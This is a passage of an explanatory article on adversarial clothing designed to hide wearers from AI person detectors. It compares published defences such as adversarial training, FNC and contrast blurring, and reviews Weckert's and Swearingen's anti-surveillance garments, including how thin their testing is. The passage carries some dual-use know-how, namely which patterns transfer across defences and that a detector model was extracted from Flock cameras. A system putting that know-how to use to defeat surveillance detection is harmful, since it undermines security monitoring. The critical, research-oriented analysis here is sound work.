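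Steep overhead views also hide the cloth, because the head and shoulders cover the chest. In simulation, the AdvSerial pattern's ASR fell to 57.3% at camera elevations of 80 to 90 degrees, while AdvTexture and NatPatch stayed above roughly 75%. *AdvSerial* explains that its pattern relies on features on the torso, whereas a uniform texture remains visible on the shoulders. Repetition should help with this kind of occlusion, since the small piece of cloth still in view contains much the same pattern as the rest.

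## Defences tested against clothes patterned all over

Nearly all the detectors in the experiments so far had no defences against adversarial patterns. Many such defences exist, but most were designed to counter a single small patch. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested nine defences against a patterned shirt and trousers.

### Four families of defence

Five of the nine defences clean up the image before it reaches the detector. LGS tones down places where brightness changes sharply from pixel to pixel. IDBD and Jedi search for areas with high entropy, meaning unusually varied pixel values. SAC and NAPGuard each use a second neural network trained on examples to recognise patches.

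FNC and APE work inside the detector. They cap the unusually large values that patches tend to produce in the network's intermediate layers.

Adversarial training changes the detector itself by teaching it to give the right answer on images altered to fool it. Zhang and colleagues used an existing detector that had been trained against faint noise, which changed no pixel by more than 4/255 of its range, but not against printed patterns.

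The ninth defence, UDF, adds a frame of pixels around every image. Its designers optimized the frame together with attacking patches so that it counteracts them.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and includes it in the optimization. Many defences do well until someone tests them against an attack of this kind.

### A patch one and a half times as wide

Zhang and colleagues first tested the effect of patch size, using Faster R-CNN on the Inria photographs. They chose FNC because it makes no assumption about how large a patch is. With a patch of the usual size, the undefended detector had an AP of 0.373, while the detector with FNC had an AP of at least 0.530, even against an adaptive patch.

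They then enlarged the patch in steps. At 1.5 times the usual width, FNC did not significantly improve the detector's performance against the adaptive patch. A patch this size covers 22% of a bounding box of 100 by 200 pixels, compared with 10% at the usual width, but that is still far less than a shirt and trousers would cover.

The patch had 300 by 300 pixels at every size, so the optimizer always had the same number of values to adjust. FNC must therefore have failed because the pattern covered more of the person. It failed only against the adaptive patch, and it kept AP above 0.6 at every size against patches made for the undefended detector.

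### Four outfits and nine defences on film

Zhang and colleagues made four outfits by optimizing every pixel on a 3D body, with position jittering to allow for tailoring errors. One was for the undefended detector, one for the adversarially trained detector, one for the detector with FNC, and one for all three. Two wearers turned in a circle 4 metres from the camera. The percentages are all multiples of 1/128, so there were probably 128 frames per outfit.

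The table gives the ASR of three of the outfits against Faster R-CNN.

| Defence | Outfit for the undefended detector | Outfit for the adversarially trained detector | Outfit for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 98.44% |
| APE | 92.19% | 65.62% | 94.53% |
| LGS | 28.12% | 78.91% | 82.81% |
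| IDBD | 25.00% | 50.78% | 69.53% |
| Jedi | 78.91% | 83.59% | 87.50% |
| SAC | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| UDF | 72.66% | 71.09% | 81.25% |

The outfit designed against the undefended detector succeeded in 96.09% of frames without a defence, but in only 5.47% against the adversarially trained detector. Training on faint noise therefore also protected the detector well against a bold print that was absent from its training. LGS and IDBD also stopped this outfit in most frames.

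The outfit made for all three detectors succeeded in at least 64.84% of frames against each of the nine defences. Its optimization included only two of them, adversarial training and FNC, so the attack transferred to the other seven. Someone making such clothes wouldn't need to know exactly which defence a camera uses, but would still need full access to a hardened detector like the one in the test.

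Most defences worked best when the wearer stood side-on, where the clothes were also least effective in the AdvTexture films. From directly in front, the ASR was above 80% against every defence, though badly placed boxes may account for some of the attack's successes.

The print on these outfits did not repeat, so the results show how well the defences work against a pattern that covers most of the wearer. Any lesson for repeating cloth is limited to the effect of that coverage.

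### Why removing the pattern can remove the person

A defence that deletes suspicious regions works only if enough of the person remains for the detector to recognize. Deleting a whole patterned shirt and trousers leaves little more than the head, hands and shoes. This can hurt detection even when the print is harmless. The undefended Faster R-CNN had an AP of 0.885 on a rendered figure wearing Zhang and colleagues' control print of random colours. Adding SAC lowered the AP to 0.485, probably because SAC misclassified the clothes as a patch and removed them.

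Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, found a similar problem with single patches. The defences located large patches more accurately than small ones, but the detector then did worse at finding the person.

Search methods can also fail by finding nothing. In filmed tests, SAC and NAPGuard did not change the ASR of any of the four outfits. Both were trained on compact patches, which have visible edges against the clothing around them. A pattern that covers a full outfit has no clothing around it, and its edge is mostly the outline of the person.

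The AdvTexture pattern is not especially hard to find when it is small. When Zheng and colleagues used it as an ordinary patch, it lowered AP to 0.444. NutNet, a defence that uses a generative model to find regions unlike those in clean images, raised AP to 0.802. However, Zheng and colleagues did not design this attack to evade NutNet, and they left tests on clothes to future work.

Certified defences offer a mathematical guarantee, but only against patches whose size and number stay within limits chosen in advance. One of them, ObjectSeeker, requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of patches, and Zheng and colleagues report no result for it with three patches. A shirt with dozens of tiles is well outside such limits.

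### Defences tested on AdvTexture itself

Two studies tested defences against AdvTexture, a repeating texture. *PBCAT* used adaptive attacks and rendered the clothes on a 3D figure. Faster R-CNN's AP was 0.06 or less with each of ten defences that did not use adversarial training. Its AP was 0.305 with older adversarial training on faint noise, and 0.602 with the method the paper proposes.

The new method trains the detector on small patches combined with faint noise over the whole image. Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against AdvTexture, with an AP of 0.016. Adding the noise raised AP to 0.249. The rest of the gain came from dividing each patch into small squares and attacking only the half of them that the detector was most sensitive to.

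Doubling the width of the training patches lowered AP against AdvTexture from 0.508 to 0.246, even though larger patches might seem better preparation for patterned clothes. The suggested reason is that a very large patch hides so much of the object that the detector has little left to learn from. The method's effectiveness also depends on the detector. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, AP against AdvTexture was only 0.168.

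#### Blurring areas of high contrast

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined adversarial training with a search for strong local contrast. Their program converts the image to grey and divides it into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. If the upper pixels of a block have brightness $a$ and $b$, and the lower ones $c$ and $d$, the program computes

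$$h=\tfrac12(b+d-a-c),\quad v=\tfrac12(c+d-a-b),\quad q=\tfrac12(a+d-b-c)$$

and takes $\sqrt{h^2+v^2+q^2}$ as the contrast of the block. With 0.4 for both left pixels and 0.6 for both right ones, the contrast is 0.2. The program averages this value over 3 by 3 blocks and flags the area if the average exceeds 0.17. A single edge of this strength, running through three of the nine blocks, gives an average of only 0.07, while a busy print with such edges in every block gives 0.2. The program repeats the test at coarser scales and blurs whatever it flags.

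Blurring removes less information than deletion because it preserves the outline of the body. Zhang, Chang and colleagues therefore argue that blurring a conspicuous T-shirt by mistake matters little, since the detector can usually recognize a person without the print. Their full method takes 57 milliseconds per image, compared with 23 without the contrast search.

They tested it on the original AdvTexture films, in which the clothes were designed to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN, and on rendered clothes designed to defeat each defence. The table gives the detector's AP, so higher figures mean a better defence.

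| Defence | AdvTexture on film, not adaptive | AdvTexture rendered, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Contrast search | 0.859 | 0.159 |
| Adversarial training | 0.990 | 0.291 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.701 |

The films of the tiled 2019 patch showed that an AP near 1 doesn't prove that an alarm would sound. But the non-repeating outfit had an ASR of 5.47% at a fixed threshold of 0.5, which suggests that adversarial training does defeat clothes made for an ordinary detector. Neither study filmed repeating cloth made to defeat a hardened detector.

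#### A rough measure of what repetition costs

In the adaptive tests on rendered figures, non-repeating clothes lowered AP more than repeating clothes did. Against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN, the free, non-repeating pattern of Zhang and colleagues lowered AP to 0.060, while the repeating AdvTexture lowered it only to 0.291. Against FCOS, the figures were 0.052 and 0.301. Without a defence, both patterns brought Faster R-CNN's AP close to zero, which hid any difference between them.

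This suggests that repetition makes a pattern considerably weaker against a hardened detector. Both studies used the same rendering method, but they report different noise limits for the adversarial training (4/255 for the free pattern and 8/255 for AdvTexture). Some of the gap could come from a more robust detector or less thorough optimization.

### Using several frames or cameras

A surveillance system can also combine many frames. In the simulated walking clips of Zhou and colleagues, AdvTexture hid the wearer in 80.7% of frames on average, but it hid them throughout the clip in only 36.8% of clips. A system that sounds an alarm after a single detection would therefore catch the wearer in the other 63%, but it would also sound an alarm at every momentary false detection.

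Checking extra frames helps less when consecutive frames are alike. If frames were independent, a wearer hidden in 80.7% of them would go undetected through ten in a row only 12% of the time, but because they are alike, the wearer would escape more often than that.

*Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022) used video of people moving in adversarial T-shirts. Its defence locates the patch in selected frames and predicts the patch's position in the frames between, which saves computation. Kaur and Kantaros (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, took a majority vote over frames to decide whether a video contained an attack, but tested this on traffic signs.

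A second camera gives a more independent view. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) cites an experiment in which a patch optimized for one view did poorly across several. Clothes patterned all over should lose less of their effect, since the pattern is visible to every camera. But they work least well from the side, and if two cameras film at right angles, one has a side view whenever the wearer faces the other. Adding a thermal camera doesn't guarantee detection, since the clothes in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* evaded detectors that use both visible and thermal images.

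Another defence, in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025), moves the camera to new viewpoints it chooses and combines what it records from each. In a driving simulator, it raised the AP for vehicles carrying a camouflage-style patch from 0.389 to 0.829. From the first viewpoint, the patches covered a quarter of the vehicle's bounding box. Moving the camera around somebody in a patterned outfit would reveal more pattern, so the result may not carry over to clothes.

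### Repetition as a clue

No published defence appears to identify adversarial clothes by their period. The contrast search of Zhang, Chang and colleagues responds to strong local differences whether or not they repeat. They also tried a Fourier transform, a standard tool for finding regular waves in a signal, and got an AP of 0.555, the same as with adversarial training alone. But they ran this test on the 2019 patch, which has no period.

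Software can measure the period of a repeating pattern, for example by comparing an image with a shifted copy of itself. If a row of pixels has the values 5, 1, 3, 5, 1, 3, the copy first matches the original at a shift of three pixels, so the period is three. *Periodicity Extraction using Superposition of Distance Matching Function* (2013) builds on such comparisons. Wrinkles complicate the task, but *A High-Speed, Real-Time Vision System for Texture Tracking and Thread Counting* (2018) describes earlier methods that track a repeating grid as the surface deforms.

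However, the camera has to capture more than one period of the pattern. If 33 cm of cloth is flat enough to use and the pattern repeats every 20 cm, only 13 cm can be compared with a copy. If it repeats every 40 cm, none of the cloth can be compared.

False alarms are a bigger difficulty, because stripes, checks and polka dots repeat too. Suppose one person in 10,000 wears adversarial cloth and one in 20 wears an ordinary repeating print. A perfect detector of repetition would then flag 500 people in ordinary prints for every real case. Detecting repetition could still help choose which parts of an image to examine with a slower, hardened detector. A repeating pattern that bends and moves like cloth is also some evidence that a person is wearing it.

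Repetition would make a known pattern easier to recognize. All garments cut from the same roll contain the same tile, so an operator with a picture of it could search for that tile without flagging other prints. The maker could respond by rerunning the optimization from different random numbers and printing the new tile.

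## Shirts and hoodies sold as camouflage against AI cameras in 2026

Two projects offered adversarial clothing to the public in the late summer of 2026. The Berlin artist Simon Weckert sells Digital Camouflage, a shirt in bright, blurry colours. Bill Swearingen, a security professional in Kansas City, raised money on Kickstarter for T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters under the name noRecognition. *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026) reports that his campaign closed on 5 September. Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?* interviews Swearingen and also names him as the man behind the campaign.

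Similar products had been on sale for years. The Italian label Cap_able makes knitwear with hidden images meant to make software misidentify the wearer. The Record's *Facial recognition’s latest foe* describes a hoodie with hidden zebras. The facial-recognition company NtechLab replied that its system works anyway, according to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*. In The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, says that the garments, which cost about $450 a sweater, cannot protect people forever.

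### Weckert's shirt and the AdvTexture code

Weckert's shirt is based directly on AdvTexture. Weckert states in *Digital Camouflage* (2026) that he trained the pattern with the code Hu and colleagues released. In Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*, he says he kept changing the pattern until the detector no longer detected a person with confidence.

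The print covers the whole garment rather than a single patch of it, according to Yanko Design's *AI Surveillance Cameras Can't See Through This Jacket*, but it may or may not repeat. The second stage of the AdvTexture method produces a repeating tile, while the generator from the first stage can cover a shirt without repeating, and Weckert does not specify which he used. An owner could check by laying the shirt flat and looking for repeated shapes.

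He developed and tested the pattern against YOLO, but again did not say which version. The name covers versions from YOLOv2 to YOLO26, and the AdvTexture shirts were less effective against a version they were not made for.

Weckert also told Dezeen that the shirt works because its saturated colours activate the early layers of the network, while its overlapping shapes break up the outline of the body that deeper layers detect. This is plausible, but he offers no experiment to support it. Testing one shirt with the same shapes in grey and another with the same colours in a different arrangement would show whether the effect depends on both.

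The garment began as an exhibit at the Ars Electronica festival in 2025 and now costs about $77 to $100, according to NDTV's *German Designer Creates $77 Shirt That Tricks AI Into Ignoring You*.

### Swearingen's 31 million tests

Swearingen trained a model to produce patterns by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the success or failure of its attempts. According to TechSpot, the model tests a pattern against detection software and changes it if the software still identifies the object underneath. This method can work from the detector's outputs alone, so it suits a black-box attack. But rawveg reports that Swearingen also had direct access to at least one detector, a YOLOv5 model file he extracted from Flock Safety's cameras, which read number plates in thousands of American communities. He tried shirts covered in text and shirts covered in human faces before settling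 on dense geometric noise.

Most of his patterns are repeating tiles. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) says this is because the fabric gets cut and the garment may be only partly in view, the same two reasons that led to AdvTexture. The size of the print is critical, which is a problem for a range that includes both sweatshirts and neck gaiters. In the earlier example, on a torso one metre around, a whole tile 20 cm wide was in view from about two thirds of directions. On a gaiter 50 cm around, the usable third of the circumference is only 17 cm, so the same tile would never be wholly in view.

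#### What "all 11 algorithms" means

Swearingen says his model has produced patterns that defeat all 11 algorithms he tested. According to hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a second-hand summary of his research, only five of these are person detectors, while four detect faces and two recognize them. All five person detectors are single-pass models from the YOLO or SSD families, so the list includes no two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN.

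Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested and was now searching for one pattern that works across many at once, so the claim does not seem to mean that one pattern defeats all 11. A different pattern may have beaten each model, but a buyer wears only one pattern. He also planned to generate a separate pattern for each garment, so a good test of one hoodie would not show how well the next one works. Separate patterns do prevent an operator who has a picture of one hoodie from using it to search for the others.

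The campaign had a goal of $5,000 and had collected $194,103 from 1,138 people by the day before it closed. Most of them had pledged before anyone published a filmed test of the clothes.

### Two demonstrations and one measured rate

The best independent account of Weckert's shirt is the reporter Jason Koebler's *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (2026). Koebler stood before a camera whose software drew a box labelled "PERSON" around him. The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself and returned when he took it away. The same thing happened when he tried again.

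That is a real effect, but two successes are weak evidence of how often the shirt works. A shirt that succeeded only 22% of the time would succeed twice out of two about one time in 20. Koebler also held the shirt up instead of wearing it, so the print faced the camera and covered part of his body in a way a worn shirt doesn't. Holding up an ordinary shirt would have shown how much of the effect came from covering him.

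Weckert's own footage does show people wearing the shirt. At Kottbusser Tor, a square in Berlin, the detector marks the passers-by but not the wearer. The marked passers-by show that the detector was running, but Weckert chose the clips and gives no distance, confidence threshold or count of failures. The reporter for Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* got the same result with a detector that runs in a web browser, which boxed the people in the background but missed the man in front. Anyone repeating this test should start from a real photograph, because Weckert labels some of the pictures on his page as AI-generated.

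For his public demonstration, Swearingen worked with the YouTube channel Donut Media to cover a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of his patterns and drive it past a Flock camera. "We proved it ..." he said afterwards, but TechSpot does not report the number of passes, the distance or any comparison with the same car unwrapped. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) also found his material light on technical detail. A car is large and rigid, so even a well-documented test would be weak evidence about a hoodie. Wilmore's *No Recognition* (2026) reports that most of the work on clothing was still simulation in June.

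The only success rates for either project come from those simulations. According to hamradio.my, patterns covering a full garment escaped the detector taken from a surveillance camera in 148 of 240 trials, or 61.7%, and escaped the public model YOLOv5s in 90%. The trials used people who had played no part in the optimization. If the trials were independent, sampling error alone would give the first rate a range of about 55% to 68%. If the same patterns produced both rates, a test on the public model would have overstated success against the camera's detector by 28 percentage points.

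The project compares each pattern with a solid black garment covering the same area, which is sensible because covering a person in anything can confuse a detector. But the count of 148 misses in 240 trials doesn't subtract the misses that occurred with the black garment. If the detector missed people wearing black in 10% of trials, the pattern would have added about 52 percentage points. A second control garment in random colours would show whether any busy print has the same effect.

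MWN Lifestyle's *Artist's 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Can Fool AI Cameras* (2026), an article on Weckert, mentions an average success rate of 86.2%, but that figure is for AdvTiles, a different print from either product's.

The security expert Bruce Schneier worries that such clothing is mostly "security theater", and in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) he sees no reason to trust it without serious testing. The AdvTexture films of 2022 would be a good model for those tests, because they show several wearers from all sides and at several distances, and use a named detector and a control print. Weckert's shirt uses the same code, but he trained a new pattern, so the shirt needs its own films.

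### The makers' own limits

Weckert's claims for his shirt are more modest than many of the headlines. He writes that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that no pattern can defeat every system under every condition. He makes no claim about the police cameras at Kottbusser Tor, because outsiders cannot test them. Dorn, in *A Vividly Patterned Digital Camouflage Shirt Designed to Confuse AI Detection Systems*, quotes him calling the shirt an art project and not a security product.

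Swearingen is more confident, but he acknowledges that a pattern that beats one model often fails against others. He keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their detectors on them. He has reason to worry, because adversarial training defeated clothes made for an ordinary detector in tests by Zhang and colleagues. But secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking the patterns, and it ends once he sells a hoodie with the pattern on it, because a camera company can buy one.

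### Missing a person and failing to recognize a face

News reports often confuse person detection with facial recognition, but these clothes affect the two very differently. A facial-recognition system finds a face, crops it from the picture, turns it into a list of numbers and compares that list with the lists for known faces.

A print on the chest lies outside the cropped image of the face, so it can't affect the face comparison. It might still interfere with the earlier step of finding the face, which searches a larger part of the picture. A patterned neck gaiter can cover part of the face, but so can a plain one, and only testing the two against each other would show what the pattern adds.

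In Swearingen's simulations, Wilmore reports, the software sometimes found the person but not the face, and sometimes missed the person entirely. When the software finds only the person, a camera system can still count the wearer and raise an alarm if they loiter, but it can't identify them by face. When the software misses the person, the wearer also escapes face detection if the system looks for faces only inside the boxes around detected people. A system that searches the whole picture for faces may still identify the wearer.

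According to MWN Lifestyle, the police software at Kottbusser Tor is supposed to recognize dangerous behaviour and does not use facial recognition. Person detection is therefore the more relevant target, though outsiders don't know which detector the system uses.

Either failure still leaves the wearer "on video," as Swearingen puts it, and a police officer can watch the footage later.

### Whether a loud print passes unnoticed

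Reporters agree that Weckert's shirt is hard to miss. Oddity Central's *World’s Ugliest Hawaiian Shirt Was Designed to Make You Invisible* (2026) says the wearer stands out "like a sore thumb", and Gizmodo calls the pattern garish. Yanko Design more favorably describes Weckert's garments as looking like bold graphic fashion, with their technical purpose "hidden in plain sight".

These descriptions are compatible. A stranger will notice the shirt but may take it for a loud holiday shirt. The reporters are poor judges of whether a stranger would suspect a technical purpose, because they already knew what the shirt was for.

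A naturalness rating doesn't account for where a garment is worn. In the AdvCaT survey, which used pictures of T-shirts, AdvTexture scored lowest. Weckert's shirt, which derives from AdvTexture, might score higher because a buttoned shirt with flowery blobs resembles familiar clothes. A genuine Hawaiian shirt would presumably score well too, but it would stand out on a grey railway platform and be much less conspicuous at a beach party.

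A conspicuous print that defeats automatic tracking may make its wearer easier for people to track. Somebody reviewing footage from several cameras can follow a pink and green shirt more easily than a grey one, and a guard who has read about the shirt may recognize it on sight.

None of this weakens the shirt as a protest, since Weckert wants it to show visibly that not everyone consents to being read by machines. Swearingen, by contrast, wants to be able to sit next to someone wearing one of his scarves and not realize it is anti-surveillance clothing, but his current patterns put function before looks, Fast Company Middle East reports.

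A memory test could measure how much the adversarial shirt stands out to people, which the survey could not. Viewers would watch a short film of a crowded street and then describe the people they remember. Some would see one person in the adversarial shirt, and others would see the same person in a real Hawaiian shirt or a plain one. The adversarial shirt would pass for fashion if viewers remembered it no more often than the Hawaiian shirt, but to pass unnoticed, it would have to be remembered no more often than the plain one.
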